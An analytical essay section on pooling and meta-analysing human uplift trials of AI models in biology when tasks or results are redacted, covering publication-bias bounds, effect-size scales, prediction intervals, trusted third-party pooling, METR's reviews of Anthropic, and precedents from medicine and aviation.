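largest bias = [Σ(1/s) / Σ(1/s²)] × φ(z) / p

Here, p is the share of trials that were published, z is the point below which a share p of the standard bell curve lies, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. For A, B and C, the part in square brackets is 0.367. With one unpublished trial, p is 3/4 and φ(z)/p is 0.424, so the largest bias in the log ratio is 0.155, and the pooled ratio could be anywhere from 1.39 to 1.90. Adding sampling error widens the range to 0.91 to 2.91, which includes 1, so a single missing trial is enough to put the finding of uplift in doubt. With three missing trials, the range including sampling error is 0.79 to 3.33.

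A conclusion based on a larger body of evidence can hold even if more studies are missing. *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) applies the method to a medical meta-analysis of 14 published studies, whose conclusion would be in doubt only if about nine more studies had gone unpublished.

The bound is rough for three trials because it treats p as a long-run probability. It also assumes that larger trials are at least as likely to appear as smaller ones, which could be false if a developer is most reluctant to publish a large trial with a clear, alarming result. Hu and colleagues offer a version with a weaker assumption, but it requires a numerical search instead of a short formula.

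### Registering trials without describing them

The Copas–Jackson bound needs only the published results and the number of unpublished trials, which a public registry could supply. Before recruiting anyone, a developer would enter the trial's planned group sizes, the broad type of participant and the expected completion date, but would not need to name the task or the model. Afterwards, the developer would mark the trial as published, unpublished or abandoned.

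The planned sizes would allow a more precise correction once there are enough trials. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (Huang, Morikawa and colleagues, 2021) uses planned sizes to estimate each published trial's chance of publication, then divides the trial's weight by that chance. A trial with a one-in-four chance gets four times its usual weight, to account for three similar trials that never appeared. The method assumes that unpublished trials reached their planned size and that the analyst has chosen the right form of selection model.

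A registry entry could still reveal sensitive information. If a developer normally publishes within three months and one trial remains unpublished for a year, readers may guess the result was alarming. Registering a trial could also alert competitors to a new model. A developer worried about either could instead publish a yearly count, such as "we completed six uplift trials and published four". That would be enough for the bound, but not for Huang and colleagues' correction. The count would have to include every completed trial, under a definition fixed in advance, so that the developer couldn't leave out an awkward trial by calling it a pilot.

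Trial registration in medicine has had encouraging but mixed results. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Turner and colleagues report that registrations rose by 73% in five months of 2005, and a US law made registration compulsory for many trials in 2007. They compared antidepressants approved before and after these changes. Among trials that the FDA did not consider positive, the share that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%. The published results overstated the standardised mean difference by 0.10 for the older drugs (0.41 against 0.31 in the FDA's files) and by 0.05 for the newer ones (0.29 against 0.24). Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

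More than half of the newer drugs' negative trials still went unpublished or appeared in a misleading form. Many journals continued to accept trials that researchers had registered late or not at all, and the US government did not collect over $5 billion in potential fines. Analysts also have to consult the registry. According to *Clinical trials registries are under-utilized in the conduct of systematic reviews*, only 35% of sampled reviews in leading medical journals had searched a registry, and about half of those searches found trials that had been completed but not published.

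Journals could enforce trial registration because drug companies wanted to publish in them. AI developers publish system cards themselves, so a similar rule would have to come from a law, a contract or an agreement among the developers.

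## Pooling effects when the tasks are redacted

If every trial is published with its effect size and standard error, and only the tasks are secret, inverse-variance pooling will still produce an average and a confidence interval. But the analyst can't tell whether the trials share an estimand, why their results disagree, or what the average describes. For example, a trial in which novices plan a purchase and one in which they grow cells could both yield a log ratio of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3.

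### How difficulty changes an effect size

With an odds ratio of 4, a success rate of 5% rises to about 17%, which is a risk ratio of 3.5. The same odds ratio raises 50% to 80%, a risk ratio of 1.6, and 90% to 97%, a risk ratio of 1.08. If three trials each found an odds ratio of 4, one on a hard task, one on a medium task and one on an easy task, their risk ratios would differ widely. An analyst who couldn't see the tasks might wrongly attribute the differences to the AI models or the participants.

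Converting all the results to odds ratios removes this disagreement only if AI multiplies the odds of success by the same amount at every level of difficulty. That could happen if AI raised everyone's ability equally and people succeeded whenever their ability exceeded the task's difficulty. But AI might instead help a fixed share of the people who would have failed to succeed, perhaps by supplying one fact they lacked. The table starts from a single result, a rise from 5% to 17.4%, and shows what the success rate with AI would be on other tasks, depending on which quantity stays constant.

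| What stays constant | 1% succeed without AI | 5% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 4 | 3.9% | 17.4% | 80% | 97% |
| Risk ratio of 3.5 | 3.5% | 17.4% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Gain of 12.4 percentage points | 13.4% | 17.4% | 62% | Impossible |
| 13% of failures rescued | 13.9% | 17.4% | 57% | 91% |

The odds ratio is the best default for pass-or-fail tasks because it never predicts a success rate above 100% and gives equivalent answers whether the analyst counts successes or failures. According to Cochrane's handbook, both kinds of ratio are on average more consistent across medical trials than differences in percentage points. But the first and last rows of the table are both possible at every difficulty, and at 50% they differ by more than 20 points. A pooled odds ratio is much more useful if each trial also publishes its comparison group's success rate, since readers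 can then convert the result for a task of known difficulty.

Policymakers may prefer percentage points. Luca Righetti co-authored the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he argues that the trial's baseline for novices will make later results easier to interpret. His example is a gain of 15 percentage points, which would roughly triple a success rate of 7% but raise a rate of 55% by about a quarter.

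Graded scores have a similar problem, because the same gain in points produces a larger standardised mean difference when participants are closer in ability to one another. The tax trial's standardised mean difference was 0.6 with a standard deviation of 20, and would have been 1.2 with a standard deviation of 10.

A very hard or very easy task may not measure uplift at all. In one of the coding tasks that Zhang and colleagues set, both groups scored zero, so there is no ratio to calculate. That result could mean that AI was useless or that it helped a lot but not enough. In the laboratory trial, 78% of the internet-only group passed the pipetting task, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.29. Someone who saw only the actual ratio, 1.05, would not know how little room there was for improvement.

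The measured effect also depends on how many steps a trial requires for success. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing each step from 50% to 62.5%, a ratio of 1.25. If success requires three such steps, and the steps are independent, the success rate rises from 12.5% to 24.4%, a ratio of 1.95. With ten steps, the ratio would be 9.3. Two teams observing the same people do the same work could therefore report very different effects if they required different numbers of steps for success.

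### What the average would describe

The five tasks in the laboratory trial show how misleading an average can be when its components are hidden. The table uses the success counts from Hong and colleagues, with 76 people in the internet-only group and 77 in the AI group. The last column gives each task's share of the weight if an analyst pools the risk ratios by inverse variance, ignoring that the same people attempted all five tasks.

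| Task | Internet only | With AI | Gain (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 4 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 66% |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 14 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 27% |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | −3 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3% |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 6 | 1.54 | 1.65 | 3% |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 4 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1% |

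The pooled risk ratio is 1.11, and two-thirds of the weight comes from pipetting. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, classes pipetting as a warm-up. A log risk ratio is most precise when most people succeed, so easy tasks get the most weight. Pooling the odds ratios gives 1.40 and spreads the weight more evenly, with 22% for pipetting. An analyst who received the five risk ratios without task names would report 1.11 without knowing that it mostly described pipetting.

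The choice of scale also changes which task AI seems to have helped with most. By risk ratio it is RNA quantification, while by odds ratio or percentage points it is cell culture. (The differences between tasks are small enough to be due to chance.)

Pooling several trials with hidden tasks would produce an average over whatever tasks the teams happened to choose, and the formula gives no extra weight to tasks that matter more for misuse.

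### Exchangeability

A random-effects analysis allows the effect to differ between tasks, but it requires the effects to be exchangeable. This means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect from one task than from another.

An analyst who can't see the redacted tasks can easily assume they are exchangeable, because he knows nothing that would tell them apart. Someone who had read them might know that three were quizzes and one took eight weeks in a laboratory, and would reject the assumption. The analyst's average could still be a reasonable guess about another task chosen in the same way, but a poor guess about a particular task that worried a government.

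The assumption is harder to defend when some tasks are public and others are not. Developers are more likely to hide tasks that are realistic and hazardous, and those tasks may well be harder, which is a reason to expect AI to have a different effect on them. AI might help more if the material is obscure and hard to find online, or less if nobody has described the work well. It would be safer to analyse public and hidden tasks separately, and combine them only if someone with access confirms that they are similar.

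### Prediction intervals and the problem of few trials

The confidence interval from a random-effects analysis shows how precisely the analyst knows the *average* effect. Anyone concerned about a new task needs a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the true effect in a new trial of the same general kind:

prediction interval = pooled effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the pooled effect. However many trials there are, the interval never shrinks below the real variation between tasks.

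For the invented trials A, B and C with a τ² of 0.1, the pooled ratio was 1.65, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 2.90. If the analyst knew that τ² was exactly 0.1, t would be 1.96 and the prediction interval would run from 0.71 to 3.8. Normally the analyst has to estimate τ² from the same trials, so the usual formula uses a larger t: 2.3 for ten trials, 3.2 for five and 12.7 for three. For these three trials, the prediction interval then runs from 0.007 to 381.

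The interval is so wide because A, B and C provide little information about τ². Their scatter is compatible with any value from zero to about 4.7. A τ² of zero would mean that AI helps equally with every task, while 4.7 would mean that the effect on a task typically differs from the average by a factor of nearly nine. Medical reviewers with few trials can use a typical τ² from the many earlier meta-analyses in medicine, but uplift research has no comparable collection.

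### Predicting the effect on an unseen laboratory task

Hong and colleagues made a prediction of this kind within a single trial. So few people completed the harder tasks that each task's own result was very imprecise, so after the trial they fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model has three main parts:

- a level of difficulty for each task
- an effect of AI on the odds of success for each task
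- a level of general skill for each participant

The model treats the five AI effects as draws from one distribution. The result is partial pooling: each task's estimate moves towards the average, and imprecise estimates move furthest. For the three central tasks together, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, while the observed ratio is 0.79, based on only nine successes.

The model predicts AI's effect on an unseen task by repeatedly drawing new participants and a new task, with its own difficulty and AI effect, and calculating the risk ratio. The predicted ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI would help at all is 85.5%.

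This prediction assumes that the unseen task is exchangeable with the five known ones, which provide little information about how much effects vary between tasks. In a rough calculation from the published counts, the five log odds ratios vary less than they normally would by chance alone, so the simplest estimate of τ² is zero. But the counts are also compatible with effects that typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.2. The width of the credible interval must therefore depend partly on the prior, which is the researchers' assumptions, made before fitting the model, about which values are plausible.

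Hong and colleagues chose between models by cross-validation, hiding one result at a time and checking how well each model predicted it. Their model scored −309.0, where higher is better, and a version that treated the tasks as unrelated scored −310.8. A gap that small is weak evidence for partial pooling. Allowing for participants' skill made a difference of more than 50 points. Because only one result was hidden at a time, the model had always been fitted to other results from the same task. Hiding a whole task and predicting its results from the other four tasks would be a better test of the 1.42.

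The tasks were also linked, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If everyone who produced virus had met that condition, 14 of the 53 eligible people with AI succeeded (26%), and 9 of the 42 without it (21%). The ratio is then 1.23, compared with 1.54 for the full groups, so some of the apparent help with virus production may be help with cell culture counted a second time. This comparison isn't randomised, because AI may have affected who became eligible, and Hong and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate such influences. But it suggests that the five tasks provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

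How well the prediction applies to another study's hidden task depends on what that study discloses. The interval accounts for variation between tasks within one trial, but not for differences in laboratories, recruitment methods or AI models. If a study describes its hidden task as "several weeks of laboratory work by novices using mid-2025 models", 0.74 to 2.62 is a reasonable first guess, though a cautious analyst would widen it.

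For a written task it would be a bad guess. Zhang and colleagues also tested novices with mid-2025 models, and their average scores with and without AI give the following ratios:

| Computer-based task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Within 0.74 to 2.62? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | No |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | No |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | No |
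| Long virology design task | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.92 | Yes |

Three of the four ratios fall outside the interval. Hong and colleagues offered their figure only for a typical task of the laboratory kind they studied, so this doesn't count against them. But it does show how an analyst could go wrong by applying the figure to a redacted task without knowing that the task was a written one.

### Laboratory and computer-based results

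The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the same two trials and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It repeats the mislabelled figure of "4.16 times more accurate", but the contrast still holds when the figure is corrected to about 3.4, since none of the laboratory tasks had a risk ratio above 1.58.

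But the distinction between physical and written tasks explains less than it seems to from those figures. The long virology task was entirely computer-based, and AI didn't help with it overall. Of the task's six parts, the AI group scored higher on the fourth, the internet-only group scored higher on the second, third and fifth, and the two tied on the first. Everyone already had the key paper, so AI's effect may depend on how much information people still have to find.

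The laboratory trial also included computer work. In molecular cloning, participants had to choose DNA fragments from a supplied list before assembling them by hand. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them completed the task, so lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks. Many people had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), compared with 12 out of 56 (21%) on the original coding.

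This reanalysis changes the likely reason uplift was low, but not the estimated uplift, because the recount covers only the AI group. The AI models often gave wrong advice about the computer-based part, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A redacted report that described cloning as "a physical laboratory task" would have been accurate but would have led readers to expect little improvement from better models.

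### Describing tasks without revealing them

People who are allowed to read the tasks, such as staff at a government safety institute, could code each one on features that reveal nothing dangerous. The table shows this coding for two tasks that are already public.

| Feature | Cell culture (Hong and colleagues) | Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or written | Physical | Written |
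| Time allowed | Up to 156 hours, shared with other tasks | 1.5 hours per question |
| Steps | Three successful rounds in a row | One answer per question |
| Success without AI | 55% | 5% |
| Scoring | Pass or fail, with unlimited attempts | Multiple-choice; several answers may be correct |
| Participants' expertise | Novices, mostly undergraduates | Novices, mostly from outside science |
| Help supplied | Equipped laboratory, but no instructions | None beyond the question |

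An analyst with only this table would see good reasons not to average the two results. The last row is necessary because the analyst could not tell from the other features that participants in the long virology task had received the key paper. The cloning example suggests that raters should also code the main steps separately when a task mixes physical and computer-based work.

The measure of a task's difficulty should be the comparison group's actual success rate, because even experts judge difficulty badly. After running pilot tests, Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the three central tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. The actual rates were 6.6% for the internet-only group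 and 5.2% for the AI group. A rater who had only read the task would probably have done no better.

At least two people should code each task separately and publish how often they agreed. Simple percentages can flatter them. Suppose two raters classify 20 tasks, agree on 18, and each call 16 of the 20 "written". If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

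kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only five or six tasks, kappa is very imprecise, so listing the disagreements would be more informative.

#### How many studies a regression would need

With enough coded tasks, an analyst could run a meta-regression, which estimates how the effect changes with each feature. The usual advice, given in Cochrane's handbook, is to have at least ten studies for each feature, and more if the studies are unevenly spread. Seven features would need at least 70 studies. In his essay for METR, Righetti proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, with more over time. At two a year, 70 trials would take 35 years.

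Even 70 studies might not separate the effects of features that occur together. If every physical task takes weeks and every written task takes hours, no regression can distinguish the effect of task type from the effect of duration.

Regressing the effect on the comparison group's success rate can also mislead, because the effect is itself calculated from that rate. Suppose the true rate is 20% in comparison groups of ten. If by chance one person succeeds instead of the expected two, the observed rate halves and the risk ratio doubles. Low success rates will therefore tend to accompany high ratios even if the true ratio never changes. An analyst can correct for this by modelling both groups' results together, which requires counts for each group as well as the effect and its standard error.

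For now, the codes are more useful for sorting trials than for regression. An analyst could pool only the trials that match on the most important features. Comparing several tasks within one trial is also informative, because the participants, AI models and rules stay the same.

### Shared tasks and harmless stand-ins

Different teams can also make their trials comparable by using the same tasks. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that groups of organisations contribute to shared task libraries, so that none would bear the full cost of designing good tasks.

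A library could help even if developers kept their most sensitive tasks secret. Each trial could include one shared task alongside its secret one. Suppose the ratio is 1.5 on the shared task in both trials, but 3.0 and 1.2 on their secret tasks. The participants and AI models are then probably similar, and the secret tasks most likely explain the gap. But in a trial with ten people per group, the shared result would be too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, and the extra task would take up participants' time.

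Shared tasks also become less useful over time. Wider use makes leaks more likely, and a developer might deliberately or accidentally tune its models to a task. As models improve, more people will reach the maximum score. A popular task could also draw attention away from what it doesn't cover. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on the others. A library would therefore need a range of tasks, replaced regularly.

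Because the real work would be dangerous, participants in the laboratory trial tried to produce a harmless stand-in, an adeno-associated virus, which cannot replicate by itself. Active Site notes that it is safer to study than influenza and generally considered simpler to build. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the cloning, and kept the tasks separate instead of using the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues caution that the results don't show whether participants could complete a whole project without further expertise or resources.

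Outsiders can't easily tell whether a stand-in makes uplift look larger or smaller. Common laboratory procedures have plenty of free guides and videos, so an internet-only group may do better on a stand-in than on the real task, leaving less for AI to add. But a public chatbot may help with a harmless task and refuse the dangerous version, in which case the stand-in would overstate what a malicious user could get from the product. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

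One interviewed expert suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a trial starts, how well its tasks represent the real concern and what different results would imply. This would make it harder to dismiss a stand-in task after an unwelcome result, though it wouldn't prove that the task was valid. A safety institute could go further and privately give the same people a written stand-in and its sensitive counterpart, then publish only how much the two effects differed.

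### Whether to pool at all

There is a good case for not pooling results when the tasks are redacted. The average may not describe any task that anyone would attempt, yet its narrow confidence interval makes it look authoritative. Misuse also depends on the tasks where AI helps most. If four equally precise trials find a ratio of 1 and a fifth finds a ratio of 5, the pooled ratio is about 1.4, and a minister who hears only that figure will not learn about the fivefold result.

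Defenders of pooling can reply that people will combine the results in their heads anyway, with weights that nobody can inspect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers some support for this. After forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial and saw each other's forecasts, the range of their biological risk estimates narrowed notably. They also predicted that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. The narrowing may have come more from seeing each other's forecasts than from the trial, but the forecasters were clearly willing to reason from a few laboratory tasks to the risk of an outbreak.

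The reply shows that readers need an explicit synthesis, but not that it has to be an average. If raters with access to the tasks confirm that they are similar, it is reasonable to pool the trials' odds ratios, provided the analyst also reports a prediction interval and each trial's result. If nobody can confirm this, it is better to omit the pooled figure and list the trials side by side, with each one's interval, comparison-group success rate and coded features.

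An analyst can still test whether AI helped with *any* of the tasks, because that doesn't require the tasks to be alike. Fisher's method combines the trials' p-values by adding up their logarithms and comparing the total with what chance would produce. Trials A, B and C have one-sided p-values of 0.31, 0.05 and 0.04, which combine to 0.02. That is fairly good evidence that AI helped with at least one task, though it doesn't show which one or by how much.

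## Pooling by safety institutes and other trusted third parties

Much of the information that published trials leave out still exists in private files. A developer that omits a standard error from its system card could give it privately to a trusted third party. Such a body receives confidential data from several holders, analyses the data and publishes only agreed results. It could also read the hidden tasks and decide whether they are similar enough to pool.

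For instance, a third party that knew trial B's missing standard error could keep B in the pool, and the pooled interval would then exclude "no effect".

### From agreement to publication

The third party first needs an agreement with each holder about which trials it will receive, who may see them and what it may publish. The worst mistake would be to let developers choose which trials to contribute after seeing the results. A single missing trial is enough to put the finding from A, B and C in doubt, and here the doubtful estimate would have official backing. It is safer for developers to commit, before recruiting participants, to contributing every trial they will run in a given period. A government body must also decide how it will answer freedom-of-information requests. British and US law both exempt some commercial and national-security material, but a developer that is unsure which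 exemption applies will probably send less.

Next, the holders transfer their data. Pooling needs only two numbers from each trial, the effect and its standard error, and neither is very dangerous. The third party needs tasks, rubrics and participants' work only for checking, and its staff can often read those on the developer's computers instead of taking copies. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". An institute could do the same, treating effect sizes as among the least confidential and rubrics as the most. Collecting everything in case it proves useful creates a much more attractive target for thieves.

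The third party then checks the data against each trial's protocol to see whether the developer analysed everyone it recruited and reported the outcome it had planned to. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found an error of this kind. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. In a small trial, such an error could change the result. Suppose three of eight people pass with AI and one of eight passes without it, which gives a risk ratio of 3. If one of the seven people recorded as failing without AI had in fact passed but their result was missing, the correct ratio would be 1.5.

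A third party can also have the same graders mark work from different trials, which no outside analyst can do. Two developers may each report an average score of 60% but use rubrics of different strictness. Regrading a random sample of plans from both trials would reveal this. Regrading requires graders whom both developers trust with hazardous material, and the developers must have kept the plans. Checks like these are better at catching mistakes than deceit, since the third party sees only the records that a developer gives it.

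The third party should register its analysis before seeing any effects. For trials A, B and C, some defensible methods give an interval that excludes "no effect" and others give one that includes it, so an institute that chose its method afterwards could report whichever conclusion it preferred. Staff should also finish coding the hidden tasks before they see the results, or they could exclude a trial with an inconvenient result as "too different". If the full plan would reveal a sensitive task, the institute can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed a word. An auditor can then confirm that the institute followed the original plan.

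#### Subtracting the public trials from the pool

Disclosure review, the check that a publication reveals nothing it shouldn't, is harder than it looks, because a pooled result can give away a secret trial. Suppose A and C are public, B is secret, and an institute publishes the pooled ratio of 1.63 with its interval of 1.07 to 2.49. The width of the interval implies a total weight of 21.5. Trials A and C account for 10.25 of that, which leaves about 11.3 for B and so a standard error of 0.30. The same subtraction with the weighted sums gives B's log ratio:

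B's log ratio = (21.5 × 0.489 − 4.85) / 11.3 = 0.50

Anyone with a calculator now has B's complete result, even though the institute rounded its figures to two decimal places.

If a pool includes secret trials from two developers, outsiders can recover only the combined result of those trials, but each developer can subtract its own result and learn the other's. The pool therefore needs secret trials from at least three developers, although two of them could still work out the third's result by sharing their own. Updating the estimate after every new trial would also reveal that trial's result to anyone who compared successive versions. An institute could avoid this by releasing results in batches.

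The review also has to cover the developers' own redactions, which the third party may not have been asked to judge. In March 2026, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its review. Two months later, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on non-public evidence, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. An agreement for pooled trials should explicitly ask the third party to judge the developers' redactions.

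Results can be published too late to be useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents would act against the companies using them, covered a month ending on 16 March and appeared nine weeks later, on 19 May. That is quick for work involving four companies, but a developer may already have a newer model by then. Agreeing on a fixed publication date before the results are known would at least prevent anyone from holding back bad results.

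### Who could run a pool

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the obvious candidates for pooling uplift trials. The UK government set up its institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Both bodies were created without legal power to demand developers' data, so they have relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024, giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. An institute can test a model with that access, but it would need a further agreement to receive the results of a developer's own uplift trials.

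Government bodies can employ people with security clearances and consult agencies that hold classified knowledge of weapons. But in June 2025 the US Commerce Department assigned CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations of national-security risks, so another body might need to run a pool with classified tasks. The UK institute has done uplift work of its own, so someone else should decide whether those results belong in the pool.

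Developers already use the institutes' findings. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic says it ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied partly on analysis by the UK and US institutes. The card omits some thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Anthropic shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models. At least one developer has therefore accepted the first step of a pool, which is sharing unpublished results with outsiders. Those partners would still need permission to combine the assessment with a competitor's.

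For nuclear risks, the government withholds more than developers do. The National Nuclear Security Administration has had a formal partnership with Anthropic since February 2024, and Anthropic uses the high-level metrics it receives to design safeguards. If the agency tested several developers' models this way, it could compare or pool the results without revealing its questions to any of them. Officials could still use the pooled estimate if they classified it, but independent researchers could not.

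The institutes also belong to an international network that governments founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It has since dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it concentrates on the science of measurement. Its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, covers automated tests and explicitly excludes human uplift studies. The guide refers readers to guidance from RAND on those studies, but says the network may address them later.

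A pool would still benefit from one of the guide's principles, that evaluators comparing results should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. ISED, writing as a member of the network, suggests that the institutes are well suited to keeping test questions that nobody should publish and to receiving findings about how to get past a model's safeguards. Institutes that can hold that material could also hold a list of standard errors.

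The Frontier Model Forum's advantage is that the developers are already members. They share a virology test through it, and in March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement for member companies to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Forum could quickly get its members to report effect sizes in one format. But its members fund it, and if it ran the pool alone, AI companies would control the evidence about their own products. It would be better for the Forum to set the format and collect the figures, and for an institute or university to do the analysis.

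None of these bodies appears to have published a pooled estimate of uplift, or announced plans for one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The investigation is a good test of how much the public can learn when an outside body sees confidential evidence and the company then redacts most of it, although it was neither an uplift trial nor a pooled analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

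Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers.

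The table compares what METR could publish with the matching parts of a pooled uplift estimate.

| Part of METR's assessment | Public? | Equivalent in an uplift pool |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement: about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise | Yes | Overall judgement about uplift |
| Trend in benchmark scores: 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Yes | Pooled effect and its interval |
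| Range of that trend under other methods of analysis: 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Sensitivity analysis |
| Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress | No | Each trial's effect and standard error |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | No | Grounds for judging the tasks similar |

The benchmark result is still usable, because a reader can calculate a standard error of about 0.16 on the log scale from its interval and see that the choice of method matters at least as much as sampling error. The overall judgement is harder to use, because METR weighed the benchmark trend against evidence it could not describe, and nobody outside METR can repeat that process or disagree with a particular step. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

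A pool of uplift trials could disclose more of its evidence than METR could. Much of METR's best evidence was commercially sensitive because a competitor could learn from Anthropic's estimates of its own progress. In an uplift trial, the sensitive parts are mostly the tasks and rubrics, which the pooling formula doesn't use. A third party could therefore publish every effect and standard error and withhold only the tasks. Readers could redo all the arithmetic themselves and would have to trust the third party only on whether the tasks were similar.

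Access also let METR correct the public account. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares that with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An uplift pool could expose a similar gap, such as when a system card describes a result as "below the threshold" but its interval extends well above it.

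METR's exercise in early 2026 came closer to pooling, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it confidential access. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four. The companies could approve which non-public evidence was published, but had no editorial control. In the public report, METR states that, except where noted, redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Four competitors can evidently agree to one outside body's terms, at least for a pilot. However, METR was assessing the risks from the companies' own AI agents and did not have to combine four sets of trial results into a single number.

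### Precedents in medicine and aviation

Medicine has a precedent for a company letting outsiders analyse its trial data independently. In 2011 the device maker Medtronic faced accusations that published studies had exaggerated the benefits of rhBMP-2, a protein that surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine. It agreed to give its full trial data to Yale University, whose Open Data Access (YODA) Project chose two separate teams, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University, to analyse them. Medtronic paid for the work but did not control it.

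Both teams published in June 2013, almost two years after the announcement. The York team found that the protein improved fusion but reduced pain too little to matter to patients, while the Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft. The small disagreement about fusion was useful because it showed readers which conclusion depended on the analysts' choices.

YODA has since taken on trials from other companies, including Johnson & Johnson, which gave it the final say over who receives the data. Vivli, a non-profit repository that opened in 2018, holds data from several thousand trials by many companies and universities. Researchers who want to use the data apply with a research plan, sign an agreement and usually work in a secure online environment. Tierney, Stewart and Clarke found that reviews using participant-level data typically take at least two years. By then, the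 model in an uplift trial would be several generations old. Much of that time is spent obtaining, cleaning and matching individual records, so pooling only effects and standard errors should be much faster.

US aviation is a closer match for routine pooling. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme in 2007. Airlines send flight-recorder data and voluntary safety reports from their crews to MITRE, a non-profit company. MITRE removes identifying details and looks for hazards across the industry. The participating airlines, about 40 in all, operate nearly all US commercial airline flights. Each can compare its own record with the industry's without seeing a competitor's.

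Airlines agreed to this because the FAA promised not to use the data to punish them and federal law protects voluntarily submitted safety information from public release. These protections also made the data harder to use. In 2013, six years after the programme began, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA's own inspectors still had limited access to the data.

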